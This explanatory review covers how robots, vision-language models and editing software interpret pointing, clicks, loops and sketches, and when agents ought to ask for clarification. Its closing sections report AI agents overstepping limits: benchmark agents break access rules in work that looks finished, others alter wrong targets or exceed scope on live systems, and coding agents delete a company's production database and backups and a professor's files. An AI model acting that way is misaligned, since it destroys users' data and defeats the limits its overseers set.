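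Research on speech gives reasons to doubt the assumption. *Reference-Based Manipulation* (2026) summarises work by David McNeill and Sharon Oviatt showing that speech and gesture form one system and usually carry different parts of the message. Gestures tend to carry spatial content, while words tend to carry relations between things. People also say more when they expect their pointing to be less exact. A bare "that one" therefore suggests that the speaker thinks the gesture is clear enough, and an agent could reasonably narrow the spread. A long description suggests that the speaker thinks the gesture is not clear enough by itself. The product rule with a fixed spread ignores this information, but this does not make the agent overconfident.

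Errors with a shared cause are more dangerous because the two cues can agree and both be wrong. For example, a speaker who has mixed up two bottles will point at the wrong one and describe it accurately. The agent can also make the cues dependent itself. If the VLM that scores the words can see the speaker's hand in the image, its scores may already reflect the pointing, and multiplying them by the gesture score counts the gesture twice. For the two bottles, this raises the left bottle from 0.54 to 0.76.

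Repeated looks can have a similar effect. The update that He and colleagues use multiplies the belief by the scores again after each observation. In one test with five objects, three of them identical red cups, ten looks without moving cut the uncertainty in the robot's belief by 60.8% when it had both words and gesture. New looks average out camera noise, but they cannot correct for a badly aimed arm. If every look returned the same scores, ten looks would raise the belief in the left bottle from 0.54 to 0.82 with no new evidence. An agent can avoid this by treating one gesture as one piece of evidence and using later looks to improve its measurement of that gesture.

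### When words and gesture conflict

He and colleagues also tested what happens when a cue is wrong. Their simulated robot searched for an object among obstacles and distractors on grids of up to 20 by 20 squares.

| What the robot received | Success |
|---|---|
| Words and gesture | 89% |
| Words only | 71% |
| Gesture only | 62% |
| No instruction | 48% |
| Wrong gesture | 17% |
| Wrong words | 9% |
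| Conflicting words and gesture | 2% |

A robot that searched without any instruction would have succeeded almost half the time, so a wrong cue did far more harm than a missing one. Conflicting cues produced the worst results, which suggests that multiplying the scores gives little protection when one of them is badly wrong.

An agent could respond to a conflict by choosing the candidate nearest the line, choosing the one with the highest combined probability, or treating the conflict as a sign that it has misread something.

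When the words are as uninformative as "that one", choosing the nearest candidate is reasonable, and the product rule gives the same answer because the word scores are all equal and cancel out. When the words do help distinguish the candidates, ignoring them leads to more mistakes, as the drop from 83% to 51% in Lu and colleagues' test indicates.

Choosing the object with the highest combined probability is the better default, and it works well for mild disagreements like the one between the two bottles. But it can fail badly when speech and gesture conflict sharply. For example, someone might point straight at a bottle and say "bring me that mug" when the only mug in view is 40° away. The language score is 0.98 for the mug and 0.02 for the bottle. With a spread of 8°, the gesture score is about 0.000004 for the mug and 1 for the bottle. The bottle's combined probability is therefore more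 than 99.9%, even though the person asked for a mug.

This happens because the Gaussian falls so steeply that a single misread arm can outweigh any words, and because the final scaling hides the problem. Before scaling, the products in the mug example add up to 0.02, compared with 0.49 for the two bottles. A low total means no candidate fits both cues. Before dividing by the total, an agent should check it against a threshold set from recorded examples.

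It also helps to stop either cue from ruling anything out completely. He and colleagues do this for words by giving even a poor match a small minimum score. If the agent applies a minimum of 0.1 to both words and gesture, the mug and the bottle score about the same, which is reasonable when either cue might be wrong. The calculation for the two bottles doesn't change, since all of their scores are above 0.1.

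A low total shows that something is wrong but not what. The speech software may have misheard "jug", or the camera may have misplaced the elbow. Or both may be right, and the list of candidates is incomplete because the person is pointing at a closed cupboard with the mug inside. The agent should therefore first check what it can easily, such as the camera view and the transcript, and then ask the person. *Multi-Modal Human-Machine Communication for Instructing Robot Grasping Tasks* describes an early robot that followed a simple version of this rule. When its information was completely contradictory, it told the user it was confused and asked for a new instruction. The support for this rule comes more from the harm caused by ignoring conflicts than from any direct comparison of the alternatives.

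### Matching several gestures to several words

"Put this next to that" refers to two things, and the agent has to work out which gesture goes with which word. Bolt's system checked where the user was pointing as they said each word. QuickSet, a later system for speech and pen described in *Just Like This* (2026), combined timing with constraints on meaning. Such constraints can stop an agent from treating a gesture at an empty part of the table as the "that" in "pick up that".

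Timing alone is an imprecise guide to which gesture accompanies a word, because gestures usually last longer than words and two in quick succession are easy to confuse. *Recognizing Co-Speech Gestures in-the-Wild* (2026) found that 97.5% of gestures started before the word they accompanied and 85.7% ended after it. At least 83% must therefore have spanned the whole word, so Bolt's rule would usually sample the hand during the right gesture. However, the study covered meaningful gestures in general, not only pointing.

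Suppose someone points twice, most clearly at 0.4 and 1.0 seconds, and says "this" at 0.9 seconds and "that" at 1.6. Matching each word to the nearest gesture in time assigns both words to the second gesture. The agent can avoid this by matching each word to a different gesture, in order, so that "this" goes with the first and "that" with the second. To do so, it has to score complete sets of matches instead of choosing a gesture for each word separately.

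*Instance-anchored interaction evidence* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that interprets videos of people at a table pointing at objects and then at the places where the objects should go. The system had to work out from the gestures which object went where. Several objects looked identical, and some moved during the video, so the system identified every object in the final frame and tracked it backwards. A small neural network then scored each object and destination ten times per second, and the system treated peaks in those scores as possible pointing gestures.

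The system looked for the highest-scoring sequence that followed a simple grammar of one or more objects, then a destination, with the pattern possibly repeated. It put every requested object in the right place in 37.6% of requests. When the researchers dropped the grammar and paired objects with destinations by the timing of their peaks, the figure fell to 21.2%. The system also had to sample the video frequently to catch brief gestures. Running the whole system on only 32 frames per video lowered success by 8.4 points.

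Averaging three trained networks raised success to 42.6%, but most of the plans also moved something extra. Only 16.9% of requests ended with the right objects moved and everything else left alone. The system sent about a third of the objects it chose correctly to the wrong destination. In one example, it picked both objects correctly but swapped their destinations because the evidence for the two objects overlapped in time. The most common destination error was confusing a tray with a basket. When a person behind the table pointed down at the tray, the fingertip covered the basket in the image. A flat image could not show which was farther away, but a depth camera or a second view might.

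### How vision-language models handle pointing

A VLM could in principle replace all of these steps, since it takes in the image and the words together. Tests with smart glasses, where the camera sees the wearer's own hand, have measured how well models from 2025 and early 2026 do this. Newer models may well do better.

*Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 3,100 simulated and real examples, with questions about the object being pointed at. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5 mini scored between 59% and 63%. People scored 95.9%, and random guessing on the multiple-choice and true-or-false questions gave about 30%. The researchers examined 400 errors made by Gemini 3 Pro and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B. In most of them, the model either chose an object close to the finger or ignored the gesture and chose something prominent.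 In one case the user pointed at a white jacket, but the finger appeared closer to a brown one in the image, and both models chose the brown one.

More explicit wording did not reliably help. On simulated images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% when the question used "the object I am pointing at" and 60% when it used only "this". Training on simulated examples alone raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on real ones from 58% to 72%.

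High scores on such tests can also overstate how much a model uses the gesture. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language*, had models draw a box round the target in images taken from the pointer's viewpoint. Given both a phrase such as "this object" and the position of the hand, Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 68% of the time on a mix of real and synthetic images. It scored 65% with the phrase alone, 60% with the hand's position alone, and 56% with neither. The hand was visible in every image, so even the 56% was not pure guesswork. But telling the model where to look for the gesture added only a few points, and people scored above 90% with either cue. Accuracy on real images rose from 70% to 82% when the researchers had the model judge the finger's direction, follow a line from the hand, and then check the objects along it against the words.

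In *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?*, Choi, Miles and colleagues (2026) tested models on 300 real videos. GPT-5 identified single pointed-at objects 75.6% of the time but correctly answered only 53.6% of questions about a sequence of gestures. But the largest open model they tested scored 71.4% on both.

Choi and colleagues also compared ways of supplying the hand's position to a smaller model, InternVL3-8B. Extra training on pointing videos brought it to 68.5% on single objects. Drawing an arrow from the fingertip raised this to 70.2%, while drawing the finger joints on the image lowered it to 57.1%. Adding a small network that converted the three-dimensional joint positions into a form the model could process gave the best result, 75.0%. Without the extra training, the model did worse with hand-picked frames showing each gesture at its clearest than with 32 frames spread across the video.

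Xiao and colleagues tested VLMs as a check on their system's uncertain destinations. They marked the competing places with letters and asked which one the person meant, with a reminder to consider the direction of the finger and arm. The two models changed 51 and 55 of the 124 answers they checked, but the number of correct destinations rose by only two and one, respectively. In the tray and basket cases, the models relied on the fingertip's position in the image, repeating the original mistake.

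A VLM did better when it received the results of the geometric calculations as text. On the pointing tasks, a larger Qwen model succeeded in 22.6% of requests with the video frames alone. It succeeded in 37.4%, close to the system's own result, with only a timed list of likely gestures and their scores. With both the list and the frames, it succeeded in 29.7%, because it overrode the measured gestures with its own interpretation of the images.

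## Reading clicks, circles and sketches on a screen

When someone clicks on a document or draws a loop on a photo, the software records the exact coordinates and time, whereas a camera has to estimate where a finger points. A fingertip on a phone can still hit the wrong button, but the error is millimetres, compared with about a metre when someone points across a room in ordinary video. But the coordinates don't show how much of the content the user means, what they want done with it, or whether the mark is an instruction at all.

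### What the coordinates leave open

A click on a letter in a table is also a click on the cell, row and table that contain it, so measuring the click's position more precisely won't show which one the user means. Software has long used conventions to settle this. In many text editors, one click places the cursor, a double click selects a word and a triple click selects a paragraph. This works for people who have learned the convention, but someone who clicks once on a table and types "make this bigger" probably isn't following one.

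Users can also draw the same mark to request different actions. A loop may select something, emphasise it for a reader, or show where the user wants a circle drawn. Arrows are even more ambiguous. In *How Well Do Models Follow Visual Instructions?*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested image editors on pictures in which an arrow could show the direction of the light, the wind or a billiard shot. An arrow may also connect two boxes in a diagram, or only mean "look here" in a review comment.

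Finally, a mark may have been in the document already. An agent that sees only a screenshot cannot tell a loop its user drew a second ago from one a colleague drew last week. If the colleague also wrote "delete these" beside it, an agent that obeyed would be following the colleague's instruction, not its user's. An editor can prevent this mistake if it stores each mark as a separate object, with its author and time, and passes that information to the agent.

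### From a click to a list of candidates

For ordinary software, the simplest way to list the candidates is to use the accessibility tree, a nested description of what is on the screen that screen readers use to read pages aloud. Operating systems and browsers keep this tree, and each entry in it has a role, such as button or table row, and usually a name and a position. An agent can find the smallest entry that contains the click and then work outwards, from the text to the cell, the row, the table and the window. This gives it the possible scopes from smallest to largest, often with names it can use when talking to the user. But the tree usually treats a photo or a map as a single item, and badly built pages leave entries unlabelled.

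Inside a picture, the agent needs segmentation, which means finding an object's outline from its pixels. The best-known tool is Meta's *Segment Anything* (Kirillov and colleagues, 2023), which turns a click into a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the clicked object. It returns three masks for a single click because one point often fits several things. For example, a click on a shirt may mean the shirt or the person wearing it. A model that had to give one answer would learn to average the valid masks, producing a shape that matches neither the shirt nor the person. Three masks are usually enough to cover a whole object, a part, and a part of that part. During training, the researchers corrected only the mask closest to the labelled answer, so the other two could represent other interpretations.

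The model also gives each mask a score, but an agent should not treat these scores as the probability that the user meant a given object. They estimate how accurately a mask outlines some object, so clean outlines of the shirt and of the person can both score highly. To choose between them, the agent needs the user's words. "Make this blue" suggests the shirt, while "crop to this" suggests the person. A second click or a box round the target also removes most of the ambiguity.

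Meta's later versions keep this design and add to it. SAM 2 (2024) follows the clicked object through a video. It can still produce several masks for an ambiguous click, but if nothing resolves the ambiguity, it carries only the highest-scoring mask forward. SAM 3 also accepts a short description and finds everything in the image that matches. *VibeEdit* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of input to build training pictures for an image editor. SAM 3 outlined an object from a box, another program moved the object, and SAM 3 found it again from a description. For an instruction like "this shirt", an agent could combine a click with a description, using the word to settle the scope and the click to settle which shirt.

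### Clicks as instructions to a robot

DeicticVLA, the robot controller built by Yanagida and colleagues, lets a user direct a robot in a real room by clicking on a screen. The user sees the robot's overhead camera image on a tablet and clicks on the relevant objects, such as a toy and then a basket. SAM 2 turns each click into a mask and updates it about 30 times a second as the objects move. The controller receives the masks along with the user's words, or with the fixed phrase "follow visual instruction" if the user only clicks. The system keeps one mask per click and doesn't check whether the user meant only part of the object. This is reasonable for blocks, bowls and stuffed toys but would be less so for a drawer handle.

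In simulation, the researchers compared four ways of giving the masks to the controller: drawing a red box around the object, greying out everything else, feeding the mask in separately before the network processed the image, and feeding it in afterwards. In familiar scenes, all four succeeded about 95% of the time. But when the scene held eight identical bowls, the red box raised success by 16 points for words with clicks and by 11 points for clicks alone, compared with the same controller without the box. None of the other methods added more than 6 points.

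On the physical robot, the researchers fed in the mask after image processing, partly to leave the camera image unchanged. The table compares that controller with one trained on words alone.

| Task | Trials | Words (trained on words alone) | Words and clicks | Clicks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block, familiar wording | 24 | 71% | 50% | 46% |
| Pick up a block, new combinations of words | 16 | 13% | 63% | 63% |
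| Fill a bowl, familiar wording | 15 | 80% | 73% | 53% |
| Fill a bowl, counting from the other end | 15 | 7% | 87% | 87% |
| Put away a familiar toy | 40 | 68% | 78% | 75% |
| Put away a new toy of a familiar kind | 24 | 67% | 96% | 96% |

Clicks helped most when the wording was new. A controller that had learned "the second bowl from the right" almost never found the second from the left. A click doesn't depend on which end the bowls are counted from. With familiar wording, the controller trained on words alone did better on both block tasks. In the failed block pickups, the robot tended to grasp whichever block looked large in its wrist camera, even though the mask marked the right one.

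Learning to use clicks also made the controller worse at following words. When given only instructions in familiar wording, it succeeded at picking up blocks 29% of the time, compared with 71% for the controller trained only on words. The researchers suspect that the second stage of training contained too few examples with words alone. They did not measure how often SAM 2 outlined the wrong thing, so it is unclear how much of the remaining failure comes from misreading the click.

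### How well models read drawn marks

An agent can also draw the mark onto the image and let a VLM interpret it. *VP-Bench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models this way on more than 30,000 marked photographs, with multiple-choice questions about whether a mark was present, how many there were, where they were and what they indicated. People averaged 90.0%, and the best model, the open InternVL3-78B, scored 88.0%. The average over all models was 78.6%, which varied a lot with the shape of the mark.

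| Mark | People | Average of models |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 97% | 87% |
| Small numbered or lettered tag | 89% | 85% |
| Oval | 95% | 85% |
| Outline of the object | 88% | 85% |
| Arrow | 93% | 80% |
| Filled area | 85% | 70% |
| Scribble | 83% | 69% |
| Dot | 91% | 67% |

The most important questions for an agent were about which object a mark indicated. Models averaged 70% on these questions and people averaged 84%, and no model scored above 81%. Counting loops or identifying which corner they were in was much easier.

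Dots came last, which matters because a click drawn onto a screenshot is a dot. An agent that has the coordinates can do better by looking up the element under the click and drawing a box round it, or by giving the model the element's name. In a separate test of recognising clearly marked interface elements, the models averaged about 93%. A single model can also handle some shapes much worse than others. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 scored 94% with boxes but only 50% with ovals, so a product built on it might fail on hand-drawn loops even if it passed every test with boxes.

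Describing the mark in words can improve results with little effort. Adding a sentence that explained what kind of mark to expect raised InternVL3-78B's score from 51% to 80% on filled areas and from 69% to 82% on dots. It didn't always help. Another large model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, fell by three points on dots. An agent could use the same sentence to add information the image can't show, such as that the user drew the red loop and the blue one was already there.

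The style of a mark can matter as much as its shape. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, gave nine models the same photos and questions with 16 styles of marker. In one task the models had to judge which of two marked points was closer to the camera, and in the other they had to match a marked point on an object to the same point in a second photo. Changing only the marker shifted accuracy by as much as 21%. On one small test, using squares instead of circles put the small InternVL3-8B ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The size of the marker and the position of its label usually mattered more than its colour or shape, and no style was best for every model.

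A developer therefore can't assume that a model will read a user's own strokes as well as it read the markers in a test. The developer could redraw the user's loop in a style that has worked well with that model, or train the model on varied marks. VibeEdit was trained on strokes of many shapes and widths, all with red as the main colour. When Zhao and colleagues tested it with blue and yellow strokes, its score changed by at most 0.6 points out of 100.

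Reading a mark is harder when the question goes beyond the marked image. *V2P-Bench* (2025) puts a mark on one frame of a video and asks about the whole video. People scored 88.3%, OpenAI's o1 71.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 69.8% and GPT-4o 65.4%. Gemini scored 72% with dots and 63% with arrows, while GPT-4o scored 63% with dots and 70% with arrows. Some of that difference may be chance, because the benchmark divides 1,172 questions among eight kinds of mark. Even so, the results don't support a universal ranking of marks. All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well score higher.

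### Sketches and arrows as commands

Some marks convey an action as well as a target, so the agent has to work out both. In *ScribbleEdit*, Ren, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested image editors on 250 pictures with hand-drawn marks showing whether to remove, move, flip, enlarge or shrink an object. They gave the editors a fixed text explaining what each kind of mark meant, such as a crossed-out circle for removal, without naming the edit each picture required. A separate program then compared each picture before and after editing to identify the edit the model had made.

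The best of seven existing editors, Google's Nano Banana, made the right kind of edit 32.9% of the time. An editor that made the same kind of edit every time would score 20%. Nano Banana nearly did this, scoring 100% on removals and 4% on moves. The 100% is misleading, because the editor often changed the picture more or less at random and the program counted the result as a removal. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 scored 81% on enlargements and 0% on removals.

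Ren and colleagues trained the open editor OmniGen2 on about 24,000 artificial examples, which raised its score from 22% to 66%. Adding a small network that recognised the type of mark and passed this to the editor as an extra input raised the score to 93.6%. Versions trained on a single operation, which never had to work out the action, averaged 96%. So the editor could carry out the edits but had not understood the marks. However, the result applies to a fixed set of marks, and a user who has never seen the list may cross something out to mean "wrong colour".

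Naming the action in words makes the task much easier. Zhang and colleagues paired every mark in their tests with a written instruction. Nano Banana Pro, the best of 17 models, scored 94 out of 100 on removing objects and 75 on moving them. The older Nano Banana scored 47 on moving, compared with 4% in a separate test where it had to infer the action from the marks alone. The two tests used different pictures and scoring, but the written verb probably accounts for much of the gap.

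Scores fell when one picture held several instructions. Nano Banana Pro averaged 85 on single edits, 80 on pairs and 75 on sets of three, while GPT-image-1 averaged 59, 47 and 43. The researchers had checked that the marks did not overlap, so the models failed at combining the instructions. An agent could avoid part of this problem by making one marked edit at a time.

VibeEdit lets users edit a picture with marks and short notes instead of a full written instruction. The user circles a chair and writes a colour next to it, scribbles over something to remove it, or draws an arrow between two circles to move it. On 419 pictures, many with several similar objects, VibeEdit scored 79.9 out of 100, as judged by GPT-5.6 Sol. Other editors scored between 19.8 and 46.4 when given the same marked pictures, including the notes. Researchers also tested six of these editors with written instructions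 averaging 21 words, and they scored between 49.8 and 67.4. Converting a mark into a sentence before acting on it may therefore be safer for an agent whose model has no special training on marks.

Part of VibeEdit's advantage comes from giving the component that draws the new picture the clean original and the user's marks as two separate images. Before the final stage of training, VibeEdit scored 67.8 with separate images and 58.6 when Zhao and colleagues gave that component a single image with the marks drawn on top. A model that receives only the combined image has to work out which red lines belong to the picture. Other editors sometimes left the user's loops and notes in the finished image.

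Once an agent knows what action the user wants, it still has to decide how literally to take a line. VibeEdit treats marks as rough, so a loop need not follow the edge of the chair. *SI-Edit* (2026) describes an editor that treats a sketch as exact. If the user draws a longer outline for one petal of a flower, the editor stretches the petal to fit. A curve round a petal could be a careful new outline or a quick way to select it. A wrong guess either deforms a petal the user only wanted to recolour or ignores a careful drawing. A line that follows most of the petal's edge and leaves it in one place is probably a new outline, while one that stays clear of the edge all the way round is probably a selection. If the software has separate tools for drawing and selecting, the user's choice of tool is stronger evidence.

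Roboticists have tried sketches too. Yanagida and colleagues chose clicks for DeicticVLA partly because different people's clicks vary less than their sketches.

### What Magic Pointer does with a selection

Google's Magic Pointer, a cursor for its Googlebook laptops, handles much of this ambiguity by limiting the choices. *Here's what Magic Pointer processes on your Googlebook* (Keverenge, 2026) reports how Alexander Kuscher, who directs Google's laptop and tablet products, explains the process. The cursor does nothing special until the user activates it. The laptop then works out locally which things on the screen the user could select, such as an email, an image or a block of text, and highlights them. If the user selects something and asks Gemini to act on it, the laptop sends the selected content to a model in the cloud.

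Choosing the action is a separate step. Bonggolto (2026), in *Magic Pointer app listing offers an early look at Gemini on Googlebooks*, describes Google screenshots in which selecting a picture of plants brings up suggestions including "Search with Lens", "Create image" and "Buy now". Mirchandani (2026), in *Gemini in Chrome can now see exactly what you're looking at*, reported that Google began adding a "Select from screen" tool to Gemini in Chrome in June.

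Requiring activation removes most of the doubt about whether a movement is an instruction. People move the cursor all day for other reasons, and Google found that some employees moved theirs about a mile in a workday. The highlighting shows users what an action would apply to before anything happens, and the suggestions let them pick an action instead of relying on Gemini to infer one. The design adds a step, and it helps only when the right candidate is highlighted, so someone who wants two sentences from a highlighted paragraph still has to say so.

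### Two rows or three

In the table example, the user has drawn a loop around two whole rows and 45% of a third, and typed "delete these". The word "these" suggests more than one thing but could mean two rows or three. The loop and the words allow at least five readings.

| Reading | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Delete two rows | The loop is loose on its other sides too, or the third row has different content |
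| Delete three rows | The loop fits tightly elsewhere, or the three rows share something that the next row lacks |
| Delete only the cells inside the loop | The loop stops well short of one side of the table |
| Clear the contents and keep the empty rows | The table is a form with a fixed number of rows |
| Delete comments or highlights inside the loop | The user has just been working through comments |

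A fixed rule would be simple, but the common ones give different results. Selecting every row that the loop touches gives three rows, while selecting only rows that it fully encloses, or only rows that it covers by more than half, gives two. The design program AutoCAD uses two of these rules, and its users have to learn the difference. Dragging a box from left to right selects only what is completely inside it, while dragging from right to left also selects whatever it crosses. A fixed rule also loses information about uncertainty, because a row that is 45% covered is treated the same as one that is 5% covered.

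The agent should first check which 45% of the row the loop covers. If the loop's lower edge crosses the whole row just above the middle, the user may have meant either two rows or three. If the loop covers the row's full height but only the first few columns, the user may have wanted particular cells.

Suppose the lower edge of the loop runs straight across. If the user meant two rows, the line is 0.45 of a row too low, and if they meant three, it is 0.55 of a row too high. Those errors are nearly equal, but people often leave a gap around what they circle, and the top of the loop shows how large this user's gap is. The agent can use that gap to work out where the lower edge should be under each reading, then score its distance from the actual edge with the same Gaussian curve that robots use for pointing. The calculation below uses an invented spread of 0.3 of a row. For the last column,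 the agent takes the rows' status to favour the three-row reading by four to one, because all three rows are marked "cancelled" and the fourth is not.

| Gap above the first row | Belief in two rows, from the loop | Belief in two rows, with the shared status |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 of a row | 94% | 80% |
| None | 64% | 30% |

With a loose loop, the two-row reading remains more likely even when the content favors the other reading, but with a tight loop the content is enough to change the result. An agent that looked only at the 45% would miss both effects. An editor could replace the invented spread with a measured one by recording where people's loops fall around selections they then confirmed. Ideally, it would record mice, pens and fingers separately, because a fingertip hides the line it is drawing.

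These percentages compare only two of the five readings. A user would draw the same loop to remove the rows or to clear their contents, so its shape can't help the agent choose between them. If the agent highlighted the selected rows before acting, the user could spot a wrong count, but wouldn't see that the agent had confused removing with clearing unless the preview also showed the resulting table.

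## What wrong guesses and needless questions cost

If an agent deletes a third row that the user wanted to keep, the mistake does almost no harm as long as the user notices and presses undo. It does far more harm if the row held an unpaid invoice and the user has already sent the table to an accountant. Asking "two rows or three?" would have taken a few seconds, but an agent that asked about every loop the user drew would be slower than deleting the rows by hand. To decide when to ask, an agent needs some estimate of the harm a wrong guess would do and the time a question would take.

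| Cost of a wrong guess | Robot brings the wrong bottle | Editor deletes the wrong row |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Vinegar goes into a pan that needed oil | An invoice disappears from the table |
| Work of undoing it | The robot carries the bottle back and fetches the other | One press of undo, or a search through old versions |
| Errors nobody notices | The bottles look alike, and the cook never checks the label | The totals still look plausible |
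| Later steps built on the mistake | The cook adds the rest of the ingredients | The accountant uses the totals in a tax return |
| Lost trust | The person stops sending the robot | The user goes back to deleting rows by hand |

The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more later steps it can affect and the harder it tends to be to undo.

Asking takes time and interrupts users, who may have turned to something else and have to remember what the agent is asking about. Questions with obvious answers annoy people. Users who get too many questions may start approving whatever the agent proposes without reading it, and then the questions no longer protect them.

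Most measurements of these costs come from typed instructions, and the robot experiments on trust mostly used scripted failures instead of misread gestures.

### Finished work that hides a mistake

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, measured how agents behave when written instructions leave something out. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder or producing a sales report. Each task had a full version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal (what to produce), the context (which data and tools to use) or the constraints (what the agent may open or change) were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, for a total of 20,160 runs.

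Software checked each run for completion (the agent did the required work) and compliance (it followed the rules in the full version). A run succeeded only if it passed both checks.

| Instruction | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Agent asked | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
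| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Unclear goals and unclear context mostly led to unfinished work, which a user can see. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points on average but lowered compliance by 73 points, so the agents usually finished the job but broke a rule while doing it. The finished work may not show the violation. In one task, a DeepSeek model produced byte-for-byte identical reports on website traffic in twelve runs, although it had broken the access rules in five of them.

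The 73-point drop probably exaggerates how often a careful agent would go wrong, because the checks included rules the agent had never received. One task was to find three meeting times and draft an invitation. The full instruction banned the agent from opening protected profiles and validation files. The version with missing constraints left out the ban and told the agent to use any readiness or validation material "that appears useful", so many human assistants would have opened the files too.

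Guessing also used computing time. Agents processed about 181,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run when the context was ambiguous, compared with 107,000 when they had full instructions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agents spent some of the extra effort finding and comparing possible data sources, work that the answer to one question might have made unnecessary.

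Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so the last column of the table is an estimate. When an agent asked a question, the researchers replaced that run's result with the average for the same model and harness on the full version of the task. Success rose by 24.1 points when the goal was missing, about 8 points when the context was unclear, and only about 3 points when the constraints were unclear. Average compliance in the unclear-constraints case was still only 30.1%.

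Clarification therefore mainly recovered unfinished work and left most of the violations in place, largely because the agents seldom asked about constraints. Their questions reached 37.0% of the failures that full information could have fixed when the goal was missing, but 4.2% when the constraints were missing. An agent that doesn't know what to produce can tell that it is stuck, but one that doesn't know about a rule has no obvious reason to stop. Better questions could recover more than the estimate suggests. For the questions the agents did ask, though, the estimate is generous because it assumes complete answers, ignores any rule the agent had broken before asking, and leaves out the user's time.

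Performance on clear instructions did not reliably predict performance on unclear ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded most often with full instructions but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models when instructions were incomplete. The harness affected how often agents asked questions. With incomplete instructions, they asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three harnesses.

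### Acting on the wrong thing

Typing "delete the old one" can leave the target open, just as saying "that one" does. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, which tests what coding agents do with such instructions. It contains 69 kinds of task involved in running and updating live software, such as deleting old code branches or restarting a service. The researchers based each one on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool.

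Each instruction had 32 versions, making 2,208 in all. The versions of an instruction shared the same files, tools and correct action, but differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they named the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared system. Five combinations of model and coding program carried out the instructions without asking for permission before each step.

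The agents changed the wrong thing, went beyond the intended scope, or did both in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the combination. In many of the other runs they took no action. When they did act, these errors occurred in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. The error rate depended most on how precisely the instruction named the target.

| Among runs in which the agent acted | Target named exactly | Vaguest target |
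|---|---|---|
| Did the right thing and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Changed a wrong target | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Went beyond the intended scope | 31.4% | 87.0% |

Vague wording about the action did less damage, because an agent can often work out what to do once it knows what to do it to. The size of the possible harm barely changed how often agents acted, from 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained to 64.0% when it would spread to a shared or live system. A cautious person would have held back much more often in the second case.

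Agents went beyond the intended scope most often in tasks that involved shared settings, doing so in 59.8% of runs on tasks such as directing web traffic and 77.2% of runs on tasks that changed shared capacity or monitoring. The rate for other kinds of work was between 14.4% and 37.6%. An agent in a document editor can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If a user clicks on one heading and types "make this bigger", and the agent edits the heading style, it will enlarge every heading in the document.

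Some of this overreach had nothing to do with vague targets, since it happened in almost a third of the runs even when the instruction named the target exactly. Two of the three models were small and from 2025, so stronger models may do better. The ranking of the causes is more useful than the exact rates, and it suggests that an agent should be most careful when it isn't sure which thing the user means.

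Similar mistakes have happened outside tests. In spring 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses depend on. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy used for testing. It found mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by itself. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, the deletion took nine seconds, included the backups, and led to a 30-hour outage.

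Ji and colleagues treat this as a failure of scope, because the user meant the task to stay within the staging environment but nothing in the instruction enforced that limit. However, Chandler reports that the agent also had instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked. Clearer wording might therefore not have stopped it, but denying it access to the live database would have.

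A second case shows how much the damage depends on whether a copy survives. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Claude to renumber pages and lost his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. The agent blamed the deletion on its own carelessness, so it may have understood the request but carried it out badly. Baude recovered the files from Dropbox, whereas PocketOS could not restore its data from the backups that its agent could reach.

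### Trust after a robot's mistake

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people each solve six shape puzzles with a robot arm, taking turns to place the pieces. The robot made no mistakes in the first puzzle. In the second, fourth and sixth, the researchers had it freeze for 15 seconds, put a triangle where another shape belonged, or close its gripper too loosely to pick up a piece.

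Participants rated their trust in the robot at 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle and 5.69 after the first failure. Trust was still at about that level by the third failure. Whether the robot repeated one kind of failure or made three different ones made no significant difference to trust. Every participant saw failures, so we can't tell from this experiment how much trust would have changed without them.

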